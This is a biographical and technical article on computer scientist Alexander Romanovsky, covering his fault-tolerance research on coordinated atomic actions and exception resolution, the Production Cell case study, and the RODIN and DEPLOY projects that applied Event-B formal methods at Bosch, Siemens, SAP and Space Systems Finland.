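# Alexander Romanovsky: Career and Work in Computer System Dependability

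## Education, posts and editorial work

Alexander (Sascha) Romanovsky is a computer scientist and emeritus professor at Newcastle University in England. He studies dependability, the degree to which people can justifiably trust a computer system to deliver its service, and above all how a system can stay safe when part of it goes wrong. His early publications, from 1990 onwards, deal with programs that recover from their own errors while running several activities at once. He later coordinated RODIN and DEPLOY, two European projects on mathematical methods for developing software, and since 2011 he has led work on SafeCap, a toolset for checking railway signalling. Romanovsky and colleagues (Iliasov, Taylor et al., 2021) reported using SafeCap over two years to verify 26 real mainline interlockings, the control systems that stop signals and points from taking up unsafe combinations, such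 as those that could let two trains onto the same stretch of track.

### From Moscow to Newcastle

Romanovsky has a master's degree in applied mathematics from Moscow State University and a doctorate in computer science from Saint Petersburg State Technical University, according to his Newcastle University staff profile, *Emeritus Professor Alexander Romanovsky*. The profile gives no dates for the degrees, but it lists him as teaching and doing research at the St Petersburg university from 1984 to 1996.

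Romanovsky first worked abroad in 1991, as a visiting researcher at a computer architecture laboratory of the engineering company ABB in Switzerland. In 1993 he was a visiting fellow in Pisa, at an information-processing institute of the CNR, Italy's national research council. He then spent 1993-94 as a post-doctoral fellow in Newcastle's computing department. These dates overlap with his St Petersburg post for reasons not given in the profile. He may have been on leave or kept a formal link with his old department. He had also taken part in European and British research projects since 1992, so his move west was gradual.

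### The vocabulary of dependability

A few terms recur in all his work. A program that fills a water tank and must never let it overflow can illustrate them.

A *fault* is a cause of trouble, such as a programmer's wrong formula for turning the sensor's signal into litres. An *error* is the wrong internal state that results, as when the program records 300 litres while the tank holds 900. A *failure* is wrong service as seen from outside, which here means that the valve stays open and the tank overflows. The distinction is useful because a fault can sit in a program for years without causing an error, and an error caught in time need not become a failure. *Fault tolerance* means designing the system to catch errors before they cause failures.

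*Error recovery* replaces the wrong state with a correct one. In backward recovery, the program returns to a state it saved earlier, such as the last reading that passed a check, and tries again from there. In forward recovery, it moves to a new correct state, for instance by treating the tank as full and closing the valve. Backward recovery works even when nobody knows what went wrong, but it cannot undo a physical effect such as spilled water. Forward recovery suits physical equipment better, but the designer has to foresee the kind of error and know a safe state to move to. *Exception handling* is the program structure that signals an abnormal event and passes control to code that handles it. For example, a reading of minus 40 litres raises an exception, and the handler shuts the valve and alerts an operator.

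*Formal verification* comes at the problem from the other side. It is mathematical proof that a model or program has a stated property, here that no sequence of steps can make the tank overflow. Often the property is a *safety invariant*, one that must hold at the start and after every change of state. Let x be the number of litres in the tank and M its capacity, both whole numbers. The invariant is x ≤ M. Suppose the program can do only one thing, add a litre, and does so only when x < M. Two statements then need proof. The first is that an empty tank satisfies the invariant, 0 ≤ M. The second is that adding a litre preserves it:

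x ≤ M and x < M together imply x + 1 ≤ M.

Each of the two is a *proof obligation*, a logical statement that must hold for the verification to succeed, and both hold. If the programmer had forgotten the check x < M, the second would become "x ≤ M implies x + 1 ≤ M", which is false for a full tank, and the failed proof would lead the programmer to the missing check. The proof assumes that x is the true water level, so it would not detect the wrong conversion formula.

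### First papers and Randell's group

The earliest work listed on dblp's *Alexander B. Romanovsky*, his page in a widely used computer science bibliography, is a 1990 paper with I. V. Shturtz for a conference on parallel processing in Dallas. Its title, *Transparent Structurization of Parallel Processes for Backward Recovery*, describes the problem that occupied him for the next decade. Two papers followed in 1992. One, with Shturtz and V. R. Vassilyev, dealt with fault tolerance in object-oriented programming, which builds programs from units that combine data with the operations on them. The other, which he wrote alone, treated synchronisation, the relative timing of concurrent activities, as a framework for designing fault tolerance into distributed systems. He published another solo paper on synchronisation in 1993, and Newcastle University lists one more with Shturtz from that year,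 on recovery for "non-program objects". He was therefore already working on recovery among several processes at once before his fellowship at Newcastle, which was an obvious place to continue that work.

The group there had grown up around Brian Randell, who came from IBM in 1969 to be professor of computing science. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brian Randell*, in 1971 he set up the project that opened research into software fault tolerance, and introduced the recovery block. Britain's science research council, the Ministry of Defence and others funded later projects on dependability. The group faced a problem particular to software, since a spare copy will usually work when a hardware part wears out, but a copy of a faulty program contains the same fault.

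A recovery block deals with this by keeping different routines for the same job. The program first saves its state, then runs the primary routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program discards the saved state and continues. Otherwise, it restores the saved state, runs an alternative routine, preferably one that someone else wrote to a different design, and applies the test again. If every alternative fails, the block signals a failure to the surrounding part of the program, which may have alternatives of its own.

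In a routine that sorts a list of numbers, for example, the primary might be fast and intricate and the alternative slow and simple. A quick acceptance test would check that the output is in ascending order and has the same sum as the input. This test catches many mistakes, but it would miss one that turns 3 and 5 into 4 and 4. The scheme is therefore only as good as its test, and a test that catches everything can be as hard to write as the routine itself. The scheme also helps little if two programmers make the same mistake.

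Recovery blocks in this form suit one program working alone. Once two programs have exchanged messages, one cannot simply return to an earlier state, because the other may have acted on information that is no longer valid. Romanovsky worked on this harder case in his early papers. By 1995 he was publishing on it with Randell, Jie Xu, Robert Stroud and others at Newcastle, and the collaboration led to his work on coordinated atomic actions, in which concurrent activities recover from errors together. He and Yi-Min Wang also hold a related 1997 United States patent on a method for recovering from deadlock, in which processes wait for each other indefinitely.

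### Posts, grants and a company

Newcastle University gives no date for his permanent move, his appointment as professor or his emeritus title. He probably moved in or near 1996, when his St Petersburg post ended. The Institution of Railway Signal Engineers' *Alexander Romanovsky*, a biography for a railway signalling conference in October 2019, describes him as a professor in computing science. This suggests he became emeritus later, but the evidence is weak because people still call retired professors "professor". Newcastle University's *Environment template (REF5)*, part of a submission to the national assessment of university research, lists him first among the seven members of the computing school's dependability group.

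His main research grants from 2004 onwards came from the European Union and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder.

| Project | Years | Funder | His role | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RODIN | 2004-07 | EU | Coordinator | Methods and tools for developing complex systems |
| DEPLOY | 2008-12 | EU | Coordinator | Industrial use of those methods |
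| COMPASS | 2011-14 | EU | Co-investigator | Modelling systems made up of other systems |
| PRiME | 2013-18 | EPSRC | Co-investigator | Reliable, power-efficient chips with many cores |
| TrAmS-2 | Before STRATA | EPSRC | Principal investigator | Trustworthy ambient systems |
| STRATA | 2016-21 | EPSRC | Principal investigator | Layered structure for such systems |

TrAmS-2 and STRATA were platform grants, which keep a research group together between projects rather than pay for a single study. "Ambient" systems are computers embedded in the surroundings, in phones, vehicles and sensors. According to the abstract in UKRI's public grant record, *STRATA; Layers for Structuring Trustworthy Ambient Systems*, TrAmS-2 had started from two changes in computing: power was replacing cost as the limit on such devices, and the cloud let programs and data move without anyone carrying a machine. When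 it applied for STRATA, the group had 13 projects in areas including cars, railways, space and healthcare. STRATA then brought the Newcastle researchers together with a team in York.

The STRATA idea most clearly associated with Romanovsky is "holistic fault tolerance", on which he published with Rem Gensh, Alex Yakovlev and others from 2016. A computer system has layers, from the chip through the operating system to the application, and designers usually protect each layer separately. The holistic approach plans fault tolerance across the layers, so that a designer can trade reliability against power consumption and speed for the whole system. The investigators told UKRI that experiments with many-core systems and Android apps had demonstrated the approach's applicability, but their summary of their own work contains no measurements.

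Romanovsky is also a visiting professor at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. According to UKRI, the collaboration has included joint papers and books, and training sessions for industrial engineers in Tokyo and Kyoto. He and Fuyuki Ishikawa edited *Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems Engineering* (2016), a book about systems in which software controls physical equipment.

Outside the university he is a director of The Formal Route Ltd, which develops SafeCap and sells consultancy on it to signalling companies. Companies House, the official British register, dates the company from 30 March 2011 (*Company Overview for THE FORMAL ROUTE LIMITED (07583770)*) and gives the same day for his appointment. The STRATA team told UKRI that it had created the firm, but the company is five years older than the grant, so the team more likely adapted an existing company for this purpose. Iliasov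 and colleagues gave his company address as the contact for their 2021 paper, so at least one of the people reporting on SafeCap had a commercial interest in it. Industrial knowledge and real signalling data are hard to get without such ties, but the ties make outside checks on the published results more important.

He has continued to publish as an emeritus professor. Newcastle University's list of his publications includes *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (2025) and *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (2026). He wrote the second with Alexei Iliasov, his closest collaborator on SafeCap and a fellow director of the company.

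### Editing and conferences

By May 2025, dblp had indexed 27 volumes with Romanovsky as an editor and about 160 of his conference papers. The volumes date from 2001 to 2019, and most grew out of workshops and conferences.

Romanovsky's editorial work began with exception handling. With Christophe Dony, Jørgen Lindskov Knudsen and Anand Tripathi, he edited *Advances in Exception Handling Techniques* (2001) and *Advanced Topics in Exception Handling Techniques* (2006), which both grew out of workshops at a European conference on object-oriented programming. He was also a guest editor on the subject for *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, a leading journal in the field, with Dewayne Perry and Tripathi in 2000 and with Alessandro Garcia and Valérie Issarny in 2010. The subtitle of the 2010 section, "From Requirements to Software Maintenance", reflects an approach in which engineers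 plan for abnormal events from the start, whereas programmers often write exception handlers late, as a patch on finished code.

The four volumes of *Architecting Dependable Systems* (2003-07), which he edited with Rogério de Lemos and Cristina Gacek, applied similar thinking to software architecture, the large-scale arrangement of a system's parts. Five other volumes from the same decade covered multi-agent systems, in which partly independent programs have to cooperate. He also helped to organise two seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, on atomicity, the property that an operation appears from outside either to have finished or not to have started. The first seminar led to *The Atomic Manifesto* (2005), a joint statement by 13 researchers, including Randell.

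Two series of meetings were closer to his own research. He co-edited volumes from SERENE, on software engineering for resilient systems, in 2008, 2013 and 2017. RSSRail, on the reliability, safety and security of railways, was first held in Paris in 2016, then in Pistoia in 2017 and Lille in 2019, and he co-edited the proceedings of all three. The Newcastle researchers launched RSSRail with ClearSy, a French company that applies formal methods to railways, and UKRI lists the conference among the results of that partnership. He was also general chair of the European Dependable Computing Conference in Newcastle in 2014.

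In 2019 he co-edited both volumes of proceedings from SAFECOMP, a long-running conference on computer safety, held that year in Turku, Finland. The second volume collects papers from five workshops, including WAISE, on safety engineering for artificial intelligence. Editors of conference proceedings need not share the views in them, so the volume does not show what Romanovsky thinks about AI. He does not list AI safety or AI governance among his research interests at Newcastle University. His closest work to the subject is a group of papers with Luke Martin, from 2015 to 2017, on advisory systems for trains and on knowledge-based systems, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules.

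## Fault-tolerant concurrent programs: designs and laboratory case studies

Suppose two programs control the water tank, one reading the level and the other running the pump. Each saves its state from time to time to allow backward recovery.

1. Both programs save their state.
2. The pump program sends a message that the pump is off.
3. The level program receives the message and saves its state again.
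4. The level program sends a new reading to the pump program.
5. The level program detects an error in its own state.

The level program returns to its second save, which it made before sending the reading. The pump program has then acted on a reading that no longer exists, so it must return to its only save, which cancels its message about the pump. But the level program had received that message before its second save, so it must return to its first, and both programs are back where they began. Randell described this *domino effect* in 1975. With more programs and more messages, a single error can undo all the work so far.

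### Conversations

Randell's remedy was the *conversation*, which makes the processes save, test and recover together. Xu (1999) gives the rules in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, a Newcastle doctoral thesis that Randell supervised. Each process saves its state on entering, and while inside it may communicate only with the other participants. If any process detects an error, all of them restore their saved states and try their next alternative routines. The processes leave together after passing their acceptance tests. In the tank example, both programs would save their states before exchanging any messages, so the error in step 5 would roll both back only to that point.

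The scheme has drawbacks. The designer must decide where each conversation begins and ends, and a process that never arrives can make all the others miss a deadline. Information can leak through data shared with outsiders, a problem known as "smuggling". Two American researchers, Gregory and Knight, ran into such problems when they tried to add a form of conversation to Ada, a language common in safety-critical systems. They concluded in 1989 that language designers might have to start from backward recovery and build everything else around it.

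Romanovsky and Lorenzo Strigini took a less drastic view in 1995. According to Xu, they offered a limited but practical way to program conversations with Ada's existing facilities. In *Implementing Atomic Actions in Ada 95* (1997), Wellings and Burns noted that none of the well-known commercial languages directly supported atomic actions, groups of steps that take effect as a single unit. Programmers therefore had to build the structure themselves and could not rely on a compiler to catch violations of its rules.

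### Coordinated atomic actions

Conversations suit processes that cooperate. Database designers developed the *transaction* for processes that only compete, as when two bank customers draw on one account. A transaction either completes or has no effect, and its intermediate results are hidden from other transactions. Many real systems need both mechanisms. In a factory, for example, a robot and a press cooperate to load a piece of metal while other machines compete for the robot.

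*Supporting and Controlling Complex Concurrency in Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Xu, Randell and colleagues, 2021), a paper from about 1998 that appeared online much later, examined some 15 proposals for extending transactions to cooperative work. Most of the proposals let the smaller transactions inside a large one see each other's unfinished results. Xu and colleagues objected that the smaller transactions then lost their all-or-nothing property and still could not communicate freely.

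Its own solution was the *coordinated atomic action* (CA action), which Xu, Randell, Romanovsky, Cecília Rubira, Stroud and Zhixue Wu had introduced in 1995.

1. The designer defines a set of *roles* and names the external objects, such as a stock record, that the action will use.
2. Threads, which are separately running sequences of instructions, each take one role. The action starts when every role has a thread and a stated precondition holds.
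3. The roles cooperate through objects local to the action. They use external objects under the rules of a transaction, so outsiders see no unfinished changes.
4. Some of the threads may enter a smaller, nested action. The outer action cannot end before the nested one does.
5. If a role raises an exception that it cannot deal with alone, all the roles stop normal work and run their handlers for it.
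6. An acceptance test checks the result, and the threads leave together.

There are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | External objects | Signal to the surrounding program |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hold the intended result | None |
| Exceptional | Hold a lesser result that the designer specified | A named exception |
| Abort | Have their original values again | An abort exception |
| Failure | May be in any state, because undoing the changes may have failed | A failure exception |

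The last row matters because it covers the case where recovery fails. In that case, the surrounding action or a human operator learns that the state is unreliable. Xu also expressed the properties of CA actions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds before and after an event. One formula states that every acceptable result passes the acceptance test. Xu did not include the converse, so a wrong result may also pass, as in the sorting example above.

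Undoing changes is hardest with physical equipment. *Frameworks for designing and implementing dependable systems using Coordinated Atomic Actions* (Capozucca, Guelfi and colleagues, 2008), which Romanovsky co-wrote, separates objects that can restore themselves from those for which the designer has to write a compensation procedure. That procedure might even consist of calling a maintenance engineer. Under its rules for recovery, an action tries forward recovery once, then turns to backward recovery if that raises a further exception. If backward recovery also fails, the action's outcome is failure.

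### Several exceptions at once

Two concurrent threads may raise different exceptions at almost the same time. Running both handlers could make matters worse, since each may assume that the rest of the system is working correctly.

For example, an action on the tank might have two roles, *valve* and *level*. The valve role raises *v* if the valve sticks open, and the handlers for *v* open a drain and watch the sensor until the level is safe. The level role raises *s* if the sensor fails, and the handlers for *s* close the valve and treat the tank as full. If both exceptions arise, neither response works, because the first needs the sensor and the second needs the valve. The designer therefore defines a third exception, *b*, which covers *v* and *s*. Its handlers call an operator and shut down the main pump, although this also cuts off other tanks.

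These three exceptions form a small *exception graph*, with *b* at the top and an arrow from it to each of the others. Roy Campbell and Randell had proposed a tree in 1986, which Xu's thesis generalises to a graph because one exception may belong under several combinations. A "universal" exception sits above all the others and covers anything the designer has not provided for. It usually leads to abort or failure. With *n* basic exceptions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, counting each exception on its own, so a complete graph for ten exceptions needs 1,023 nodes below the universal one. In practice, designers leave out combinations that cannot occur and let the universal exception cover the rare ones.

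If the roles run on different computers, they also have to agree on which exception to handle. Romanovsky, Xu and Randell addressed this problem in *Exception handling and resolution in distributed object-oriented systems* (1996) and again in *Concurrent exception handling and resolution in distributed object systems* (2000). The algorithm in Xu's thesis works as follows.

A thread that raises an exception reports it to all the others in the action. A thread that receives such a report first abandons any nested action it is in, which may raise another exception. If it has no exception to report, it suspends its work and notifies the others. These messages give each thread the state of all the others. Among the threads that raised exceptions, the one with the highest identifying number finds the covering exception in the graph and sends it to the others. Every thread then runs its handler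 for that exception.

For the tank this takes three messages: *v* one way, *s* the other way, and then *b*. In general, each of *N* threads sends a message to the *N* − 1 others, and one thread sends *N* − 1 more with the decision:

N(N − 1) + (N − 1) = N² − 1.

In the worst case, the new algorithm needs N² − 1 messages for each level of nesting. The 1996 algorithm could need 3N(N − 1) messages per level, so for ten threads the maximum per level fell from 270 to 99. In Campbell and Randell's original scheme, the number of messages grew with the cube of N.

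If the handlers do not fully succeed, the threads carry out a second, simpler exchange to ensure that they all signal compatible outcomes. If any thread reports failure, they all signal failure. If one requests an abort, they all try to undo their changes, and if an undo fails, the abort becomes a failure.

Xu proved that the main algorithm cannot deadlock and always finds the right covering exception. The proof assumes that messages arrive in order and that no computer or communication line breaks down during the exchange, so some lower layer has to hide such breakdowns. This is a substantial assumption for a fault-tolerance mechanism, and Xu acknowledged that removing it would be far from trivial.

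The group also built a prototype in about a thousand lines of Ada. Its test program ran the same sequence 20 times. Each time, one role raised an exception, a nested action had to abort, and the abort raised another exception. All 20 repetitions took about 94 seconds with message delays of up to 0.2 seconds, 111 seconds with delays of up to one second, and 227 seconds with delays of up to 2.2 seconds. Increasing the time needed to find the covering exception or abort a nested action had less effect, so communication contributed most to the running time, as the formula would suggest. The new algorithm also ran faster than Campbell and Randell's in a test with three threads, where the older algorithm searched for the covering exception six times and the new one searched once. The test programs were artificial and used long, deliberately chosen delays, so the figures support the comparison between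 algorithms but do not predict the speed of a real controller.

### The Production Cell

For a more realistic test, the group used the Production Cell, a model that the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe based on a local metal-processing plant. FZI created it in 1993 to compare formal methods, and by 1999 more than 35 research groups had worked on it. In the original version, machines never fail. *Using coordinated atomic actions to design safety-critical systems* (Zorzo, Romanovsky and colleagues, 1999) describes a control program for that version, which the group designed with CA actions, wrote in Java and ran with FZI's graphical simulator.

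In 1996 FZI published a harder version with a second press, more sensors and a long list of possible failures. A feed belt carries a metal blank to a table, which turns and rises. One arm of a robot moves the blank from the table to a free press. After forging, the other arm puts the finished plate on a second belt, which carries it out. The machines must not collide or drop a blank in the wrong place, and production must continue if one press breaks down.

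The Newcastle design divides this work into 12 main CA actions, most of which pass a blank from one machine to another. *Exception Handling in Multiparty Interactions* (Randell and Zorzo, 2021), another early paper that appeared online later, used a similar division. A machine can move only inside an action, and the program switches it off before the action ends. Since no machine can take part in two actions at once, the robot cannot reach into a press while the press is forging. If a programming mistake calls the actions in the wrong order, the worst result is that all the machines stand still. The designers could therefore check safety action by action, and leave the order of work and its efficiency to a separate part of the program.

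The failures under study were broken sensors, motors and magnets that did not respond or stopped unexpectedly, and lost or stuck blanks. Detecting a failure was often easier than identifying it. If the robot releases a blank over a press but the press sensor reads zero, the blank may have fallen elsewhere, the magnet may not have let go, or the sensor may be broken, since a broken yes-or-no sensor also reads zero in FZI's model. The program cannot distinguish these cases, so it stops the cell in a safe state if it can and sounds the alarm. If a press fails to move in time, a software stopwatch detects the fault, and the cell continues with the other press. Backward recovery was of little use because forging cannot be undone, so the program had to catch its own errors before it sent a command to the machines.

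Xu, Randell and colleagues (2002) reported in *Rigorous development of an embedded fault-tolerant system based on coordinated atomic actions* that the design could handle any two of the listed mechanical and sensor failures at the same time. They also used model checking, in which a program searches a model's possible states for one that breaks a stated property. This revealed "some very subtle residual bugs" in early versions of the design, which the team judged would have been difficult to find in other ways. The result is good evidence for combining the two methods. It is also a sign of how hard recovery is to design, since specialists had missed the bugs.

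The model checking covered only the design, so the program code could still contain mistakes. In an earlier study, *Formal Verification of a Coordinated Atomic Action Based Design* (1998), co-author Canver represented each CA action as a single step from a precondition to a postcondition, leaving out what happens inside the action. Such a model can expose a bad combination of actions, but only on the assumption that each action works correctly internally.

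The simulator also has limits. The case study is more convincing because FZI, not the Newcastle group, chose the task and the failures. But FZI also specified that a broken sensor always returns a known value, that sensor readings and commands always arrive intact, and that a faulty motor simply stops. Real sensors can drift and give wrong but plausible readings, which this design might never detect. A simulation also cannot show how often each failure would occur in a plant, or whether the extra software would prevent more stoppages than it caused.

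### Overheads, limits and use

Capozucca and colleagues compared two Java frameworks for building CA actions. The older one, DRIP, supported a looser scheme that let programmers add as many layers of exception handling as they liked, so they could break the CA action rules without noticing. The newer one, CAA-DRIP, enforced the rules. It also reused the same controlling threads for normal work and recovery, so an action with *n* roles that went through both forward and backward recovery needed *n* threads instead of 3*n*.

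The team timed actions with 100 to 3,000 participants, 50 runs each, in which every role did only a trivial calculation.

| Participants | Normal run, DRIP | Normal run, CAA-DRIP | Run with an exception, DRIP | Run with an exception, CAA-DRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 s | 0.55 s | 0.76 s | 0.61 s |
| 1,000 | 0.98 s | 0.99 s | 7.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 3,000 | 4.9 s | 4.9 s | 284 s | 5.1 s |

The two frameworks performed almost identically when there was no exception. When there was one, the older framework took up to 58 times as long, a ratio it reached with 2,800 participants. The difference in memory was much smaller, 173 against 159 megabytes for the largest action with an exception. The experiment did not include a program without CA actions, so it does not measure the overhead of the CA action structure itself. Few control systems have 3,000 roles in one action, and with 100 roles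 the gap between the frameworks was modest.

A more serious limit is that CAA-DRIP had no way to specify when an action must start or finish, and the team said that its features were not sufficient for real-time systems. Its main example was nevertheless an insulin pump, which measures a patient's glucose and delivers doses automatically. Three different algorithms calculated each dose, and a vote decided between them. If a serious fault occurred, the program stopped delivery and sounded an alarm. The team argued that a patient could safely do without the pump for a while, so deadlines were less critical than in air traffic control. The team simulated both the sensor and the pump in software because suitable devices were not yet on the market.

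There is little sign that CA actions spread beyond research. The factory and the pump were simulations, and later work such as Castor Filho and Rubira's *Implementing Coordinated Error Recovery for Distributed Object-Oriented Systems with AspectJ* came from a university. Castor Filho and Rubira pointed to one likely obstacle: many mainstream languages handle exceptions as if a program did only one thing at a time. To use CA actions, a company would have had to adopt a research framework and train its programmers in it.

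### Mobile agents and the 2007 essay

Romanovsky, Iliasov and colleagues later applied some of these ideas to mobile agents, programs that can join and leave a group as people move with portable devices. Their middleware, CAMA (context-aware mobile agents), puts cooperating agents in a "scope", which has roles and hides its communication from outsiders. The agents exchange data through a shared store and can pass exceptions to each other. A scope resembles a CA action, but it cannot require all agents to leave together, because a phone may lose its signal at any moment. The group tried CAMA on university demonstrations, such as software to support a lecture, which provide little evidence about commercial use.

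In a short essay, *A looming fault tolerance software crisis?* (2007), Romanovsky argued more broadly that the software meant to tolerate faults was itself becoming a cause of failure because developers gave it too little care. A year later, Capozucca and colleagues similarly complained that the main trend was to concentrate on normal behaviour and ignore what systems do when faults occur.

The North American blackout of August 2003 lends the argument some support. Alarm software stalled at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. When the server running it failed, a backup automatically took over the stalled program and failed within 15 minutes. The operators did not realise how little they could see. But bad fault tolerance was only part of the cause, as overgrown trees and poor coordination between grid companies also contributed.

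The group's own experiments are in some ways better evidence. Timing DRIP only in normal runs would have revealed nothing wrong with it, and the Production Cell team needed a model checker to find the bugs in its recovery design. Both cases suggest that ordinary testing can miss weaknesses in recovery code. They don't establish a crisis, which would require figures on what share of failures begin in such code and whether that share is rising.

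It is also unclear whether more elaborate recovery is the best response. Every handler adds code that runs rarely and may contain its own faults, so a system that can safely stop may do better with a simple shutdown. Even the Production Cell, which had elaborate recovery mechanisms, usually responded to a failure by stopping and calling the operator. Aircraft and pacemakers cannot safely stop, so Romanovsky's case for designing recovery from the start is much stronger for them.

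## Formal methods tried in companies: RODIN and DEPLOY

The Production Cell team wrote its recovery design first and then searched it for mistakes. In Romanovsky's two European projects, RODIN and DEPLOY, engineers would instead build a design in small steps and prove each step before taking the next. Both projects used Event-B, a notation in which a model consists of a state, invariants and events that change the state.

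Event-B is mainly the work of the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. He had earlier created the B method, which Siemens already used for railway software. Romanovsky's group adopted Event-B and extended it, chiefly for systems that must cope with failures.

### Refinement and the Rodin platform

The water tank program is already almost an Event-B model. Its state is the number of litres, x, and its invariant is x ≤ M. Its one event, *fill*, adds a litre and can happen only when the event's *guard*, x < M, is true.

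This abstract model leaves out how the program knows the water level. *Refinement* adds such detail in a second model, with a proof that the second does nothing the first would forbid. Suppose the second model has a sensor that can fail. It needs two new variables: r, the sensor's reading, and *ok*, which is true while the sensor works. A new invariant ties the reading to the real level:

ok = true implies r = x.

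A new event, *break*, sets *ok* to false and r to any number. The program cannot access x, so the refined *fill* has the guard "ok = true and r < M". When *fill* adds a litre, a working sensor's reading also rises by one. Refinement produces a proof obligation to show that the old guard permits the event whenever the new guard does.

(ok = true implies r = x), ok = true and r < M together imply x < M.

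This holds because the first two statements give r = x. If the designer had forgotten to check *ok*, the obligation would lose its middle statement and become false. A broken sensor might read 300 litres in a full 900-litre tank, and *fill* would then make the tank overflow.

The proof does not cover how a real program would detect a broken sensor, perhaps by comparing it with a second one. That would take a further refinement. Also, once the sensor breaks, this model never fills the tank again. This is safe but useless, and the invariant x ≤ M allows it because it does not require the program ever to add water.

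The Rodin platform generates the proof obligations, tries to prove them automatically and shows the user which ones remain unproved. It also checks that formulas make sense. Hoang (2020) explains that Event-B reads conditions from left to right in this check, so "y ≠ 0 and 10 ÷ y > 2" passes, but the reverse order fails because the division comes before the test for zero.

The user must still choose what to model, write the invariants and finish the remaining proofs, often by finding another invariant that makes them possible. The user must also avoid contradictory assumptions. If a model assumes in one place that M is 900 and in another that M is 800, any statement can be proved from them. In Romanovsky and Jones (2012), *Final Assessment and Integration Results*, the company Space Systems Finland complained that Rodin ignored this problem, so even a careful user could complete many proofs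 without noticing it.

### From RODIN to DEPLOY

RODIN produced the platform as open-source software that other developers could extend with plug-ins. DEPLOY was meant to bring it into companies. The project was due to run from February 2008 to January 2012, according to Romanovsky (2008) in *DEPLOY Integrated Project*, but it finished in April 2012. The plan was for each industrial partner to use formal methods in developing real products and become self-sufficient in them by the end of the project, according to *DEPLOY Industrial Deployment of Advanced System Engineering Methods* in ERCIM News.

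The four industrial partners were Bosch, Siemens, Space Systems Finland and SAP. They worked on methods and tools with researchers from Newcastle, Southampton, Düsseldorf, Pitesti in Romania, Åbo Akademi in Finland and the Belgian centre CETIC.

Newcastle contributed mostly plug-ins. In plain Event-B, only the guards determine the order of events. The Flows plug-in lets an engineer draw the intended order and prove properties of it. The modularisation plug-in, which Newcastle designed with Åbo Akademi, splits a model into modules. Each module exposes only an interface to the others, which lists its operations and the conditions that hold before and after them. An engineer can then change the inside of one module without redoing proofs elsewhere. The older B method has a similar feature. A third plug-in adds operating modes and fault tolerance to models.

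### Bosch, Siemens and SAP

Each company wrote its own chapter of the final assessment, which Romanovsky edited with his Newcastle colleague Cliff Jones.

| Company | What it modelled | Position in April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Cruise control; a system that stops and restarts a car engine | Wanted several problems solved before full use |
| Siemens | Operating modes of a train control system; track data | Used one tool, ProB, on all current projects, but not yet Event-B |
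| SAP | Messages between services; business processes | Planned to introduce test generation across one product area |
| Space Systems Finland | Instrument software for a Mercury probe; satellite control | No commercial use |

Before any Event-B modelling, Bosch used a separate requirements analysis method to reorganise the written requirements for its cruise control. This took about 300 working hours and cut the number of requirements by more than 40 per cent. The Event-B model then took about 120 days. For the start-stop system, Bosch first described the behaviour as state machines, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them, and the Event-B model took 45 days. Bosch attributed part of the reduction to this extra step. But the second system was a different one and the team had more experience by then, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much time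 the step saved. The figures also exclude the time spent on proofs.

The start-stop model produced 4,215 proof obligations, and Rodin proved about 90 per cent of them automatically. Of the other 425, 400 took less than a minute each, 12 took up to an hour and 13 took longer. Proof was therefore less of an obstacle than Bosch had expected. The company complained instead that Rodin crashed, slowed down on what Bosch considered a small system, and made it hard for several people to work on one model. Event-B also had no built-in notion of time and no practical way to describe continuous control, so Bosch could model when cruise control switches on and off but could not prove how well it holds a speed.

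Siemens had used the B method for more than 15 years and wanted to move from proving software correct to proving whole systems safe. Its engineers soon decided that a safety proof was pointless unless the model included failures, since otherwise it showed only that the system was safe if nothing went wrong. When they added failures, some obligations became impossible to prove. A train control system cannot be safe after every conceivable combination of failures, so the engineers needed to reason about probabilities. They managed this in a single model but not across several levels of refinement. Siemens also had trouble interesting its system engineers in formal methods. They did not want to change how they worked and thought the methods very hard to learn.

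Its success came with ProB, a model checker from the University of Düsseldorf. Train control software relies on data about the track, and Siemens had to check that the data for each line obeyed a long list of rules. In July 2008 it sent the Düsseldorf team its models for San Juan, about 23,000 lines in the older B notation. Siemens had already found four errors by hand, which took one person about a month, but did not tell the team. After the team improved ProB to handle models of this size, it found all four in about 17 minutes, though the researchers at first thought the result was a bug in ProB.

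Siemens then checked data for lines in Algiers, São Paulo and Paris, and at Roissy. In the latest versions, ProB tested nearly 19,000 statements and found about 70 of them false, though not every false statement meant a dangerous fault. The time needed to check a project fell from two or three days to two or three hours, and Siemens needed its B specialists only when something went wrong. It also kept running the older tool, as agreed with its clients. This was DEPLOY's clearest industrial result, and it used neither refinement nor Event-B.

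SAP's software developers did not want to learn mathematical notation, so the company hid it from them. Romanovsky later took the same approach with SafeCap. Developers drew business processes in a familiar form, and a program translated the drawings into models that ProB or another tool could use to generate tests. After a two-hour workshop, seven teams tried the system over two months. They asked for 47 changes, mostly to make it easier to use, and then said it was mature enough for wide use.

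SAP kept its figures on quality and productivity confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the generated tests caught more faults than the old ones. Its researchers were still maintaining the hidden formal part and did not know whether ordinary developers could take it over.

### The satellite software study

Space Systems Finland first modelled part of the software for two instruments on BepiColombo, Europe's first mission to Mercury. The model covered how the software handles commands and produces data packets for transmission. Writing the model exposed ambiguous requirements and led to changes in them, although the company could not say whether a thorough inspection would have done the same. ProB also found a deadlock in an early version of the model. Proof was less useful because most requirements specified what the software should do in a given situation, and few were safety rules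 that an invariant could express.

The company therefore turned to an attitude and orbit control system, which keeps a satellite pointing the right way and on the right path. It based the requirements on its work for GOCE, a European satellite that measured the Earth's gravity, and wrote them as an Ada program in under a month. Over the next couple of months, its engineers translated the program into Event-B statement by statement. Varpaaniemi (2010) noted in *Event-B Project DepSatSpec015Model000* that the model had all its events but only a few of the intended invariants. The engineers stopped in January 2010 because the proofs took too much work, though they thought all of them could be done.

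Newcastle and Åbo Akademi applied refinement to a system of this kind. Iliasov, Troubitsyna and Romanovsky presented the work in 2010 in *Developing Mode-Rich Satellite Software by Refinement in Event B*, and Newcastle University lists a 2013 journal version whose authors include three of the company's engineers. The work dealt with the satellite's operating modes. In a standby mode, for example, most units might be off, while scientific work needs the instrument and the pointing sensors running. The satellite is at risk if its software records one mode while a unit is still in a state that belongs to another.

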